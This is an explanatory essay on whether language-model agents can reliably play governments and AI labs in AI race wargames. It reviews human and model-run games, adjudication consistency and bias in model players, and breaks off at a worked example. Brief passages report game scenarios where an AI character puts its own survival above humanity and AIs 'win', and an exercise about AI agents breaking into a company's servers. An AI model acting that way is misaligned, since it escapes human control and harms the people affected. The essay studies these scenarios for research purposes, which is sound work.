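# Can language-model agents stand in for governments and AI labs in AI race wargames?

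## AI race wargames and what a stand-in player must get right

A wargame is an exercise in which players take the roles of rival actors, make decisions in turns and face the consequences. Armed forces have long used wargames to train officers, and by the 1960s analysts were using them to study nuclear catastrophes, which nobody could study by experiment. Practitioners call a discussion-based wargame a tabletop exercise, and a group can often finish one in an afternoon. In recent years researchers have used wargames to study the AI race, in which states or companies compete to develop more capable AI first. Taking care slows a competitor down, so a company that spends six months testing a system gives its rivals six months to catch up or move ahead.

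Until recently, people played all the parts. Some researchers now use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to make decisions for the US government, the Chinese government or the head of an AI company. We might learn something about a real race from the results, or only about the text the models were trained on or the game's rules.

Language models are appealing as players because they can play the same scenario thousands of times, whereas human games are few, take a long time and need many people. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, which took three facilitators almost four years. It estimates that planning a full-scale, multi-day wargame takes from months to more than a year. Short games also need many people. The ten exercises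 on an AI-generated virus described in *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) needed 119 participants, including senior officials.

Suppose that one game in three ends with an attack on the leading lab. An estimate of that share from 43 games has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which falls to about 3 with 1,000 games. But more games reduce only this random error. If model players attack more readily than real ministers would, the estimate will still be too high after a thousand games.

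Software has long been able to play wargames with fixed types of moves. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Snow Globe, a system that automates games in which players can write any move they like. Models, people or a mixture can handle each stage, from preparing the scenario to analysing the result, and one of the trial games was a tabletop exercise about an AI incident. *Snow Globe Multi Player AI System* (2025) describes the CIA's later use of the system for games in which people play alongside or against simulated characters. Games in which models play out an AI race, such as the AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation, are still rare. Most of the direct evidence on model players comes from simulated military crises, including a nuclear crisis tournament that the strategist Kenneth Payne staged between models, so it applies only indirectly to AI races.

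### Language models as players

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. To produce an answer, it picks a likely next fragment of a word, adds it to the text and repeats. This choice usually involves chance, so the same model in the same situation may blockade Taiwan in one run of a wargame and open talks in the next.

The prompt is the text that the model receives before it answers. In a wargame, it contains the rules, the state of play, the latest events and a persona, which identifies and describes the actor the model represents. A language model with such a prompt is a model player, and a wargame in which models fill all the roles is a model-run game. Some designers supply an action menu, a fixed list of moves from which the player must choose, while others accept free-text moves. An adjudicator, which can be a person, a conventional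 program or another model, then determines the effects of the moves.

Developers train these models in stages. The longest stage comes early and produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, such as the opening lines of a cabinet memo. Training on human feedback then shifts the model towards answers that people rate highly, which accounts for much of the helpfulness and tact that most users see. Those traits may not suit a simulated general secretary who fears losing the race.

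### Intelligence Rising

The best-documented AI race game began in July 2017, when Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) tried out an unstructured role-play with two researchers from Oxford. It got fixed rules in 2019 and an online version in 2020. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page, a session usually has four to twelve players and lasts about four hours, with each round representing two years. One of the designers told Axios in *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* that they had tried to shorten the game and failed.

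Players form four teams, two states and two technology companies. These are typically the United States and China, an American firm such as Alphabet, and a Chinese one such as Tencent. Each team has a budget and three kinds of power, which the rules call hard, soft and cyber. In every round, a team negotiates with the others and writes two policy actions in its own words, such as recruiting abroad or hacking a rival's lab. It also assigns its AI researchers to projects on a technology tree, a chart of which advances unlock which others. All teams commit to their choices before learning what the others chose.

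The facilitator then resolves everything together and narrates the result, keeping the outcomes of secret moves private. According to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides for players, the facilitator rolls several six-sided dice, and a 5 or a 6 is a success. Each die therefore has a one in three chance of success, and two groups can make identical choices but get different outcomes.

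A team wins if it safely develops radically transformative AI, the designers' term for systems that would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. It can also win by keeping one of its powers, or its budget, three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if a shared global stability score reaches zero, or if anyone develops such a system with too little safety work.

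Gruetzemacher and colleagues sort what they saw between September 2020 and July 2024 into twelve recurring patterns. When research is public, the companies almost always start to race. They lobby governments about the importance of safety while putting most of their own researchers on capabilities, then hurry to fill the safety gaps at the end. Several teams often finish the race on the same final turn. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the choice of waiting. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players knew the safety arguments well. Some groups paused earlier in the game, and the facilitators found that this often led to better outcomes.

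In these games, each state pulls its own companies into a national bloc, and nearly all states spy. In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacks to stop the leader from finishing. Agreements to slow down are uncommon and usually come from the top, for instance through nationalisation. The facilitator can test an agreement by asking each party in secret whether it complies, and usually at least one defects. Governments react late, and global stability often falls from its starting score of 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. American elections disrupt long-term plans, and the US government argues with its technology firms over autonomous weapons. All players hoard researchers and computing power. Taiwan comes up often, but a blockade of its chip exports slows AI progress without stopping it.

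The designers built some of these patterns into the game. Under the rules, companies race ahead and create problems for governments unless the governments act early, so slow government is partly an input to the game. The designers also set AI progress at a faster pace than their own median forecasts, though actual progress later caught up. The three facilitators helped design the game and wrote up the lessons, and they had filled in documentation forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They report most of the patterns with "often" or "usually" rather than counts, so there is almost no tabulated data on human choices to compare model players against.

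The players were also unrepresentative of real decision-makers. They were mostly young, well educated and from Europe or North America, though at least 39 of the games included someone who had expert knowledge of AI or was training for the field. Many players were more comfortable playing Western actors than Chinese ones, and even American players had trouble switching from a president of one party to a president of the other. A language model that reproduced these games perfectly would therefore play the Chinese government as educated Westerners imagine it.

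### The AI Futures and RAND exercises

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, runs a tabletop exercise that moves much faster. In the version that a Montréal community group advertised as *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a turn takes about 30 minutes and covers one to three months, and a session lasts three to four hours. The roles include the US government, China, a leading AI company, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when an outcome is truly uncertain. The AI researcher Steven Adler, who played the AI in one session with about a dozen people, first had to roll dice to set his character's values. The roll gave him an AI that would, if forced to choose, put its own survival above the good of humanity.

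The AI Futures team has appealed for a developer to build an online version of its wargame. In *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the team suggests that language models could play the other characters, so that millions of people could take part without a facilitator.

Two runs of the human exercise, with one participant in common, show how much the role briefs can affect the outcome. In the first, the American executive was far more worried about an AI takeover, and more competent, than the players expected a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the worried and competent player, and it also regarded American dominance in AI as unacceptable. The other human players acted as they thought their characters really would, and the AIs won easily.

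The participant attributed the reversal to bargaining power. A United States that leads in computing hardware can offer China a share of the future, and China would otherwise lose the race, so it will accept almost any deal. China has nothing comparable to offer a leading United States that does not care about takeover risk. In the game, China could not even win over Brazil, which was afraid to oppose Washington. There were only two games, chance also influenced the AIs' goals, and one of the organisers thought that China could have played more boldly. Still, the mechanism is believable, and it applies directly to model players because the role brief sets their persona. If the brief describes a worried president, even a thousand games will not show what would happen under an unworried one.

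RAND, an American research organisation, runs a quite different format called Day After AGI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, but many people use it for AI that matches humans at every intellectual task.) *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour session in which ten to sixteen people, often current or former officials, play the president's senior national security advisers. The facilitator acts as National Security Advisor, and notetakers record the discussion. RAND prepares the session's two turns in advance. Players represent the interests of an office but don't imitate anyone who has held it.

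In the scenario closest to a race, reported in the *Infinite Potential* volume by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), nobody plays China. It appears only in an intelligence finding that it will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, an American company says it has already reached AGI and asks for government support. Across six runs, players' beliefs about AGI drove their recommendations. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, while those who worried more about the technology's safety leaned towards an understanding with China. A model in the same role would bring some such belief from its training or its prompt, and the designer would need to know which.

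RAND has run this format on a larger scale than anyone else has run an AI game with human players. Rich Girven of its AGI centre counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totalling more than 1,400 player-hours, and RAND now reports hundreds of runs on its *"Day After" AGI Games* page. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues used the method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, as they describe in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026).

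### What the games are for

How good a stand-in has to be depends on the game's purpose. Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game, so a model playing the other side needs to follow the rules and respond sensibly to the human player. It can be wrong about the Chinese government in many small ways without undermining the lesson, but errors in a consistent direction do harm. For example, if the simulated Chinese government always honours its treaties, students will learn that treaties are easy.

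Wargames can also be used for exploration. Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise a classification of policy games by the RAND researcher Elizabeth Bartels, which distinguishes games that draw out experts' picture of a problem from games that look for new options. For both, a stand-in should produce a wide range of possible moves, including some that the organisers had not thought of. The moves don't have to appear in the right proportions, because a person will judge each one afterwards. RAND's exercises are exploratory, and Girven describes their goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

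Testing a hypothesis requires more of stand-in players. Bartels also has a category for these games, which vary the conditions and compare the players' decisions. Suppose researchers want to know whether inspections make a pause treaty last longer. They would run the game with and without inspections and compare the share of treaties that survive. Model players that are too trusting can still give the right answer if their trust raises the survival rate by the same amount in both versions. For example, if treaties survive in 30% of human games without inspections and 50% with them, and in 50% and 70% of model games, the effect is 20 points in both cases. But if the models honour every treaty whether or not there are inspections, the game will show no effect, and that result will describe only the models' behaviour.

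Forecasting is the hardest use because how often each result occurs in the game has to be right for real governments, not only for people playing them. The human games do not meet that standard. Nobody has shown that Intelligence Rising predicts how an AI race will end, so forecasts from a model that matched its players would be equally unproven.

### Five tests of a stand-in

These uses call for different kinds of evidence, which are easy to run together under a word like "realistic".

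| Test | What it measures | Example from an AI race |
|---|---|---|
| Rule competence | Whether a player can recall the rules, track the state of the game and work out payoffs | A model playing Alphabet remembers that it has already assigned all its researchers this turn |
| Action match | How often model and human players choose the same move | On learning that an American lab is close to AGI, the human and the model playing Beijing both order a cyberattack |
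| Distribution match | Whether model players show the same spread of behaviour as a human population, beyond the same average | Half the human teams sign a full pause and half refuse, and the model teams also split, where they might all have signed half a pause |
| Response match | Whether model players change their behaviour as people or states do when conditions change | Inspections reduce cheating on a treaty by about as much among model teams as among human ones |
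| Accuracy about real events | Whether outcomes in the game agree with what governments and companies go on to do | Games about a new chip export ban point to the countermeasure that Beijing later takes |

A model can score well on one test and badly on another. Suppose 60% of human teams race and 40% pause. A model that always races will match a randomly chosen human team 60% of the time. A model that races in 60% of its games and pauses in the rest, as people do, will match only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The first model looks like the better stand-in by action match, even though it never pauses, as 40% of human teams do.

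Accuracy about real events is hard to test because no AI race has yet run to its end. The available tests use past crises, and a model's training data usually includes how those turned out. This hindsight leakage can make a model look like a good strategist when it is only recalling what happened.

### Escalation compared with what

Much of the worry about model players concerns escalation. Researchers often score moves on an escalation ladder, a ranking that runs from concession through threats and conventional force to nuclear war, and then report how high the models' moves ranked. Escalation bias is a systematic tendency to choose more severe moves than a stated comparison group does in the same situation, so a high score alone doesn't show it. Human players of Intelligence Rising launched attacks on the leader in quite a few games and used nuclear weapons in a few. A model that did the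 same, as often, under the same rules, would show no escalation bias relative to them, however alarming its record looked.

The choice of comparison group also matters, because students, retired generals and states in real crises may all behave differently, and a model can be more aggressive than one and milder than another. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared simulated teams with national security experts who played the same fictional US–China crisis.

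The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) had an AI and a group of people each play the US National Security Council in a crisis over Taiwan. Unexpectedly, the AI council was the more cautious of the two. China invaded Taiwan in the game against the AI council and backed down against the human one. The human council had declined to use force to defend the outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu, but it sent escorted ships through the Chinese blockade and told Beijing that it regarded an attack on an American satellite as an act of war. How escalatory the human council was depends on whether one counts the force it withheld or the threats it made.

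## How a model-run AI race game works, turn by turn

In *AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation* (DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L, 2026), four language models play the companies that made them. Claude decides for Anthropic, GPT for OpenAI, Gemini for Google DeepMind and DeepSeek-Chat for DeepSeek, and the companies compete for chips, money and public standing. DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L present the game as a proof of concept from a project incubator. Its code is open, and its design borrows loosely from Payne's nuclear crisis tournament. The game is small and unfinished, but its rules are short enough to follow from start to finish, so readers can often tell which part of a result came from the models and which from the rules.

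No model plays the United States or China. Each country is a set of numbers that change through a yearly growth rule, the companies' moves, scheduled events and a jury's votes. If the US government takes over part of the country's chips, it is because the designers wrote the takeover into the scenario. We can therefore learn something from the simulation about models as stand-ins for AI labs, but almost nothing about them as stand-ins for governments.

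### Resources, values and moves

Every company has compute, capital and influence. Compute is its stock of AI chips and the electricity to run them, while capital and influence are scores from 0 to 100. A company's market income depends on its influence multiplied by its compute, and it needs capital to buy more compute, so a company that gets ahead tends to stay ahead. The game limits this by capping the two countries' combined compute at 5,000 units and allowing only half of the American total and 80% of the Chinese total to go to AI. A unit is one Nvidia H200 chip or its equivalent, and real labs own far more chips than the cap allows.

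Each country also has a number for supply chain robustness, which affects how much capital a chip costs, and one for infrastructure build-out, which determines how much new compute the country can power each year.

Companies and countries also have four value scores, again from 0 to 100: time horizon, transparency, risk tolerance and democratic tendency. These scores serve as a numerical persona. No score can move by more than five points in a turn, and another rule ties a company's scores to those of its home country.

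The action menu has seven moves, and a company can make up to two per turn.

| Move | Effect |
|---|---|
| Acquire compute | Buys chips from the national pool |
| Accelerate infrastructure | Speeds up the yearly growth of the home country's compute |
| Invest capital | Earns 10% by the next turn |
| Build influence | Raises the company's own influence |
| Publish a narrative | Shifts a value score, the company's own or another actor's, by up to five points |
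| Diminish a competitor | Lowers a rival's influence |
| Lobby an institution | Moves the home country's value scores towards the company's |

None of these moves lets a player do safety research, or test or release an AI system. The game has no endpoint at which somebody builds AGI, and nobody can cause a catastrophe by building it badly. The game therefore has no trade-off between speed and care, and a cautious company can only hold back from buying chips and hope that a jury approves.

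### One turn

Each turn represents one year. The program first adds each country's new compute and applies any event due that year. In the tariff scenario, for example, sweeping duties on AI hardware lower supply chain robustness and raise chip prices.

Each model then plans its company's moves. It can send the other models up to 500 tokens of messages (a little under 400 words). It reasons in writing and proposes its moves without seeing the others' proposals. Claude might tell GPT that Anthropic will wait for chip prices to fall, then propose to invest the company's capital and lobby Washington. DeepSeek might buy chips at the higher price and use its second move to build influence.

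Before any move takes effect, a jury of three models (a Claude, a GPT and a Gemini) reads each player's reasoning and checks its proposals against the limits on resources and values. A player whose proposal fails can revise it twice before losing the turn. The program then carries out all the approved moves at once. If the three American companies ask for more chips than their country has left, each gets a proportional share. The program also pays out the year's market income.

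Models from the same three families then judge the results. One panel, the Grand Jury, gives the world a "Universal Prosperity Score" and each company an alignment score for its behaviour that year. Another panel revises the value scores of the United States and China, using the median of its members' suggestions.

Scoring is the last step. After compute is rescaled, a company's resource score is 0.34 × compute + 0.33 × capital + 0.33 × influence. Its overall score is a sum of its resource and alignment scores, using weights chosen by the experimenter. A company that finishes with at least twice the runner-up's overall score has a "dominant win", which the designers interpret as a sign of either exceptional alignment or a dangerous concentration of power.

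The winner can depend on the weights. Suppose that a restrained company ends with 60 for compute, 50 for capital and 40 for influence, and that the jury gives it 80 for alignment. An aggressive rival ends with 90, 70 and 60, but gets only 50 for alignment. Their resource scores are 50.1 and 73.5. If resources count for 70% of the total, the aggressive company wins by about 66 to 59. If they count for 30%, the restrained company wins by 71 to 57.

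### What the runs found and what the rules had settled

The designers ran the game dozens of times, for three turns each. Companies cooperated more when they exchanged more messages, and runs with messaging had higher prosperity scores. A scheduled breakthrough in alignment research encouraged openness, and nationalisation encouraged companies to gather resources. Newer models did better than older ones. Claude improved most from its starting position, but no player achieved a dominant win. DeepSeek consistently became more transparent and democratic than its value sheet suggested, and the designers are not sure why.

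DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L describe these findings as preliminary. They report no counts or statistical tests, and they ask for longer games and many more runs. Several of the findings would be hard to interpret even with thousands of runs.

In the current version, players always tell the truth about their actions in messages, so companies can trust what they hear. This removes much of the problem that makes real agreements difficult. Honest messages also help a company's alignment score, so the game rewards the cooperation it then records. The designers added messaging because Madmoun and Lahlou had found that a simple communication channel raised cooperation between models from 0% to 96.7% in another game, so they had reason to expect more cooperation in this one.

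Messages may also affect a model differently from how they affect a person. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, took 121 proposals that model players had accepted from a partner and replayed them under different conditions. The recipient took the proposed action in 5.8% of cases without any proposal, 35.5% with the partner's full pitch, and 40.5% when the prompt only listed the action as an option, so the partner's argument seems to have added nothing. If this carries over to an AI race, a message such as "let's both stop buying chips" could succeed because it puts the idea into the prompt, and we would be wrong to call the result diplomacy. The recipients all ran on DeepSeek-V3, an old model, so the experiment needs repeating.

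A language model supplied the starting values for DeepSeek's value sheet, and the designers then adjusted some by hand. The finding that DeepSeek acted against its value sheet therefore means that the model playing it departed from another model's picture of the company. The departure was also small, since scores can move by at most five points a turn, or 15 points over the three turns. Rivals can also shift a company's scores by publishing narratives about it. The designers suggest that their architecture may encourage alignment, or that China may gain if the United States slows down to work on safety. They think that hiding information from the players might change the pattern.

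Claude's strong showing may reflect bias in the grading. Claude, GPT and Gemini are on the juries that grade the companies, and DeepSeek is not. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which model judges favoured their own text. Nobody has shown that this happened here, but one could check by removing each model from the jury when its own company is graded.

The menu has no move for making an agreement. Companies can promise each other restraint in their messages, but they cannot sign a treaty, accept inspections or punish cheating. So the game cannot show whether a pause would hold, which is one of the first things a government would want to know. The designers plan to add coordination agreements and contracts with penalties.

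In reply to a reader, they said they had seen several patterns familiar from Intelligence Rising, such as unequal power and blocs along national lines. The game's rules make both likely. Market income grows with compute, which concentrates power, and the rules assign each company to a country and tie their values together.

A useful check is to replace the models with simple rules and see which results remain. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, built a simulation in which models play the strategy teams of six fictional AI developers, a regulator and several kinds of investor over 40 monthly rounds. Ordinary code handles customers, test scores and the market. The researchers can switch the actors' decisions to fixed rules, which separates the effects of the market's structure from those of the models. They used the simulation to study whether keeping test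 questions secret makes test scores a better guide to customer satisfaction. It did on most tests, but on a few the gap between scores and satisfaction widened. They describe the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a predictor, which seems right for the AGI simulation as well.

### Snow Globe and the division of labour

The AGI simulation handles one scenario family with a fixed menu. Snow Globe is more general and is a good guide to which jobs in a wargame a model can take over. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, the Snow Globe paper, divides the work into preparing the game, playing it, adjudicating it and interpreting it. Models as well as people can do all four.

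The system consists of a "control", players and teams. The control moderates the game and can write a scenario from a short prompt, identify the main actors, invent plot developments and answer questions about the game afterwards. Each player receives the story so far, a persona and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" A team collects its members' answers and has a leader merge them into one, so an organiser could build a security council from several advisers and a president.

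The game records each move and outcome in a running text called the history, which the players read before they move again. The organisers can keep some information secret by giving each player a separate, incomplete history, but the AGI simulation does not do this yet.

Snow Globe's AI-incident case study uses HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise in which a group draws a random incident and then a series of random complications. In the published example, a company's chess robot has broken a seven-year-old opponent's finger, and one model player stood in for the whole management team. It apologised, offered to support the child's treatment and promised an investigation, a possible recall, better staff training and openness with everyone affected. In the next card, employees were furious that they had learned of the accident from outsiders, and the model responded with open forums and regular updates.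 A full game takes people twenty minutes or more, but the simulation finishes in under a minute.

The answers are sensible, though they read rather like public relations advice. The exercise never tests them, because the cards come up at random whatever the company has done, so no plan can fail. The company also has no rival that benefits while it investigates. The exercise therefore has little in common with a race, though it is a reasonable way to collect ideas for an incident plan.

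A second case study does have adversaries. The leaders of two fictional nuclear-armed countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, each want to control the province of Tyriana. The developers gave each leader either a dove persona, told to avoid war "at all costs", or a hawk persona, willing to start one. War broke out in 1 of 20 games between two doves, 4 of 20 between a dove and a hawk, and 14 of 20 between two hawks. The difference between 1 war and 4 could easily be chance, but the jump to 14 could not. The personas clearly mattered, but they told the players fairly directly what to do about war, so this is an easy test of whether a model can stay in character.

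The CIA instead used the system to give human players AI advisers. *Snow Globe Multi Player AI System* describes an April 2025 game in which six people worked on a fictional geopolitical crisis and made the decisions themselves. They could choose an assistant with a particular temperament, such as Pacifist, Aggressor or Tactician. The organisers had tried a small model, Mistral 7B, in a rehearsal, but participants treated it as a search engine and some became frustrated. It also kept drifting towards diplomatic negotiation, even when its persona called for something else. The organisers switched to the much larger GPT-4o for the game. Three-quarters of those surveyed said the assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered, though the reported fractions only work if four of the six players answered.

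### How an adjudicator decides

Wargamers have argued about adjudication for two centuries. In the 1820s, Prussian officers settled moves with tables and dice. By the 1870s, many umpires preferred their own judgement because the rules were too slow. Epstein cites a warning by the wargaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin that the adjudicator is really the dominant player, since everyone else has to act in the world the adjudicator describes.

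Designers of model-run games face much the same choice. They can write fixed rules in code, ask one model to say what happens, or ask a panel of models. The AGI simulation mixes these methods, using code to move the chips and money and panels of models to handle conduct and national values. Snow Globe leaves the whole outcome to one model, whose instructions are to "Weave these plans into a cohesive narrative" of the next month and to "Include unexpected consequences."

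Epstein compared the methods by changing only the adjudicator and keeping the moves and die rolls the same. The test used nine games of an exercise about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The players represented the lab, investigators, a regulator and others, and made 378 scripted moves. For each move, the player states how likely it is to work, the adjudicator turns this into a target number, and a roll of a twenty-sided die determines whether the move succeeds.

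A move can succeed under the fixed rules but fail when a model sets its own target. In one example, a player gives its move a 60% chance of success. The fixed rules set the target at 9 and add a bonus of 2 for the player's arguments, so a roll of 10 becomes 12 and the move succeeds. Gemini 3.1 Pro, free to set its own target, chose 12 with no bonus, and the same roll failed.

Epstein also had two models judge the same moves again, to see how often they would disagree with themselves.

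| Method | Outcomes that changed when the same model judged again | Outcomes that differed from the fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules in code | None | – |
| Rules that a model may adjust | 2.9% (Opus 5), 6.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 5.0%, 4.8% |
| One model with a free hand | 15.9% (Opus 5), 13.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 12.4%, 11.6% |
| Panel of four models with a free hand | Not measured | 10.6% |

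A model is thus much more consistent when it starts from a rule than when it starts from nothing. Replacing Opus with Gemini as the judge changed only about three percentage points more of the outcomes than running the same judge twice, and nine games are too few to be sure of even that difference. A three-turn race in which four companies each make two moves per turn has 24 moves. If a model judged all of them twice, about one outcome would change if it started from rules, compared with three or four if it didn't.

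The panel reversed 40 of the outcomes under the fixed rules, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Little of this shows in the average success rate, because the number of successes rose by only 8. Somebody who checked whether the panel was too generous would have found little wrong, but in a race it matters a great deal whether the move that succeeds is an inspection or a theft.

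Whether a published conclusion holds up when the games are judged again depends on how many rulings it rests on. In the exercise's published results, the next generation of AI agents resumed its predecessors' work in six of nine games. That finding rested on 15 rulings, and the number of games changed every time Epstein had a judge repeat its work. Another finding, that a condition on releasing future agents was adopted, rested on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games in every adjudicator's first run, and in eight games in one repeat.

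The panel gave little sign of when its rulings were unreliable. How widely its members disagreed had almost no relation to whether the panel's ruling differed from the rules (a correlation of 0.02). Members could answer that they were not sure, but none did in 1,511 individual rulings, and their lowest stated confidence was 0.56.

A method can give steady results without being accurate, and Epstein had no correct answers or human umpires to compare with, so the experiment cannot show which method is best. The fixed rules are also flawed because the player's stated odds set the target, so a player that claims 90% instead of 60% needs to reach only 3 instead of 9. An overconfident model would consistently do very well under such rules. For an AI race, the designer would need to base the odds on something outside the player's control, such as its compute or the quality of its spies.

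### How an invented fact becomes true

In Snow Globe's published crisis game, for example, the adjudicator added two events that no player had ordered. Both leaders were doves. Azuristan offered talks and money to the breakaway province, and Crimsonia offered support and diplomacy. The adjudicator then wrote that several of Tyriana's leaders had defected to Azuristan and that ethnic tensions were flaring up elsewhere in both countries. These events went into the history, and both leaders would have to treat them as facts in any later turn.

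The developers partly want this, because real crises include events that no leader planned. *Snow Globe Multi Player AI System* calls the necessary invention "hallucination with purpose". But the same mechanism also produces mistakes. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* lists two common ones: the adjudicator repeats itself from turn to turn, or it invents plans that the players never made. In a race game, the adjudicator might invent Beijing's theft of an American lab's latest model. If Washington retaliates on the next turn, the researcher counts an American escalation, even though the model playing Washington may have responded reasonably to what it was told. If the invented theft appears in many runs, it will look like a finding about China.

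*Orchestrated Reality* (2026), a paper on computer role-playing games, calls this problem "unvalidated writes". A model can assert any change to the world, and contradictions then build up unnoticed. The paper proposes storing the world as structured data outside the model, so that people can inspect it, replay it and start a new branch from any point. A narrator could still write that a lab had doubled its compute, but people could check the stored number and see that it hadn't.

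Arithmetic is a simpler source of error. Early juries in the AGI simulation used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which struggled with the sums needed to enforce limits on resources and values. If a jury wrongly lets a company increase its compute by a fifth, the company's market income the next year is also a fifth too high, because that income depends on influence times compute. The company can then spend the extra money on more chips, so a mistake in the first turn may determine who leads the race by the third. The designers say that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the problem. The simulation also has guardrails that block purchases above the caps and moves that would take capital below zero, and it makes sense to leave all such checks to code.

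Working out what happens when many moves collide is harder than arithmetic, and better arithmetic does not solve it. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model can do this in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write secret orders for their armies and fleets. The orders take effect together, and exact rules determine the next board, so any prediction can be checked. Given the current board and every player's orders, GPT-6-Sol predicted the whole next board correctly 40.5% of the time, but only 10.1% of the time in the phases when units move and fight.

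A trivial program that assumes every order succeeds got 51.1% right overall, but only 4.8% when units were moving and fighting. Qwen3-8B, a small model that the researchers trained on records of the game, beat both scores, with 65.1% and 30.8%. Training on the particular game seems to help an adjudicator more than general ability does.

GPT-6-Sol placed the great majority of units correctly and most of its errors were small, but they added up over successive predictions. The researchers had it predict five steps in a row and scored its final placement of units out of 100. It scored 96.4 when it received the true board before each prediction, but 83.4 when it had to continue from its own previous prediction. An adjudicator that narrates a race from its own earlier narration also builds on its own output, and there is no rules engine to reveal how far it has strayed.

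An AI race is very different from Diplomacy, and it has no single correct board for a narrator to find. The result matters most for races with definite quantities, such as chips, staff and the progress of each research project, where designers could at least count the errors. *RPGBENCH* (2025), a test of models as role-playing game engines, automatically measures how many state variables a model updates wrongly and what share of rounds have no errors. A race simulation could publish the same two numbers with its findings.

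### Other games with models as AI labs

Very few model-run AI race games exist so far. The closest in subject is a simplified race in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), in which models play companies that choose between slow, safe development and faster, riskier development. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) puts model players into a game about regulating AI. Both are closer to game theory experiments than to wargames with a story and a changing world.

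ETHGlobal's *DeAI simulation*, a hackathon project, has models play the United States, China, the European Union and an AI system called Aurora-9. They speak in a fixed order for a total of fifty turns and see only the messages that reach them. The game has no central coordinator, so an invented fact can't become true for everyone at once. The drawback is that the four players usually end up disagreeing about what happened, so a researcher has no agreed outcome to count.

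Contrary Research reverses the usual roles in its game based on the *AI 2027* scenario. Five human teams play the actors in the race, and an AI game master processes their moves. The organisers promise "no dice" and "no luck", with results that depend on strategy and negotiation, but Epstein's repeated rulings suggest that a model that judges freely introduces some luck, which the players cannot see.

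Simulations in which models negotiate an agreement about AI are even rarer. The closest example is a task by Le and colleagues, in which models represented organisations affected by AI policy and proposed joint moves that their partners could accept, reject or counter. In a case about a US programme to provide researchers with computing resources, the models playing Nvidia and Microsoft proposed a partnership, but according to the records, each company had contributed to the programme separately. A deal between two model players can therefore look plausible and still misdescribe how the companies work together.

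The same study raises doubts about giving every actor its own model. When the task was to predict which groups an AI policy would help or harm, one model that considered all the groups together did better than separate models with one group each. This held for all three models tested, and letting the separate models read each other's answers barely helped. The models were old, and forecasting a policy's effects differs from playing a company. Still, a designer who wants a forecast should compare a game that gives each player its own model with a single prompt that asks what all the players would do.

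## Can the models follow the race they are playing?

A model player can make a legal move every turn and still misunderstand the game. If it cuts corners on safety while playing an AI company, it may have weighed the risk against the prize, or it may have lost track of who was ahead. *Humans Are More Diverse* tries to separate these cases by testing whether models understand the rules before interpreting their behaviour. People have already played this race for money, so the study is also one of the few direct comparisons between models and humans in an AI race, though the race is very simplified.

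### The rules

The game comes from a mathematical model of an AI race that Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) developed in *To regulate or not*. In that model, which *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) also describes, teams work towards a finishing line, and a team that ignores safety gets there faster. The version that people and language models have played stops at an unpredictable moment instead, and the company furthest ahead wins.

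Two players each run a company. In every round, both choose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moves a company forward by 1.0 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each round also pays an income that depends on both choices:

| Own choice | Income if the rival plays Safe | Income if the rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

These numbers are based on a market worth 4 points a round, which the companies share in proportion to their speed, and a 1-point deduction for working safely. If one company plays Safe and the other Unsafe, the Safe one gets 1/2.5 of the market, or 1.6 points, and has 0.6 left after the deduction.

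The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it has a 20% chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company with more steps wins a prize of 100, and tied companies split it. Because neither company knows which round will be the last, neither can save an Unsafe move for the end, when the rival can no longer respond.

Only a winner pays for its recklessness. A company that wins or ties suffers a setback with this probability:

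setback risk = maximum risk × (Unsafe rounds ÷ all rounds)

A company that has a setback loses everything it has earned, including the prize. The maximum risk is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, and the players know which value applies. A company that finishes behind keeps its modest income no matter how many times it played Unsafe.

### Nine rounds, worked through

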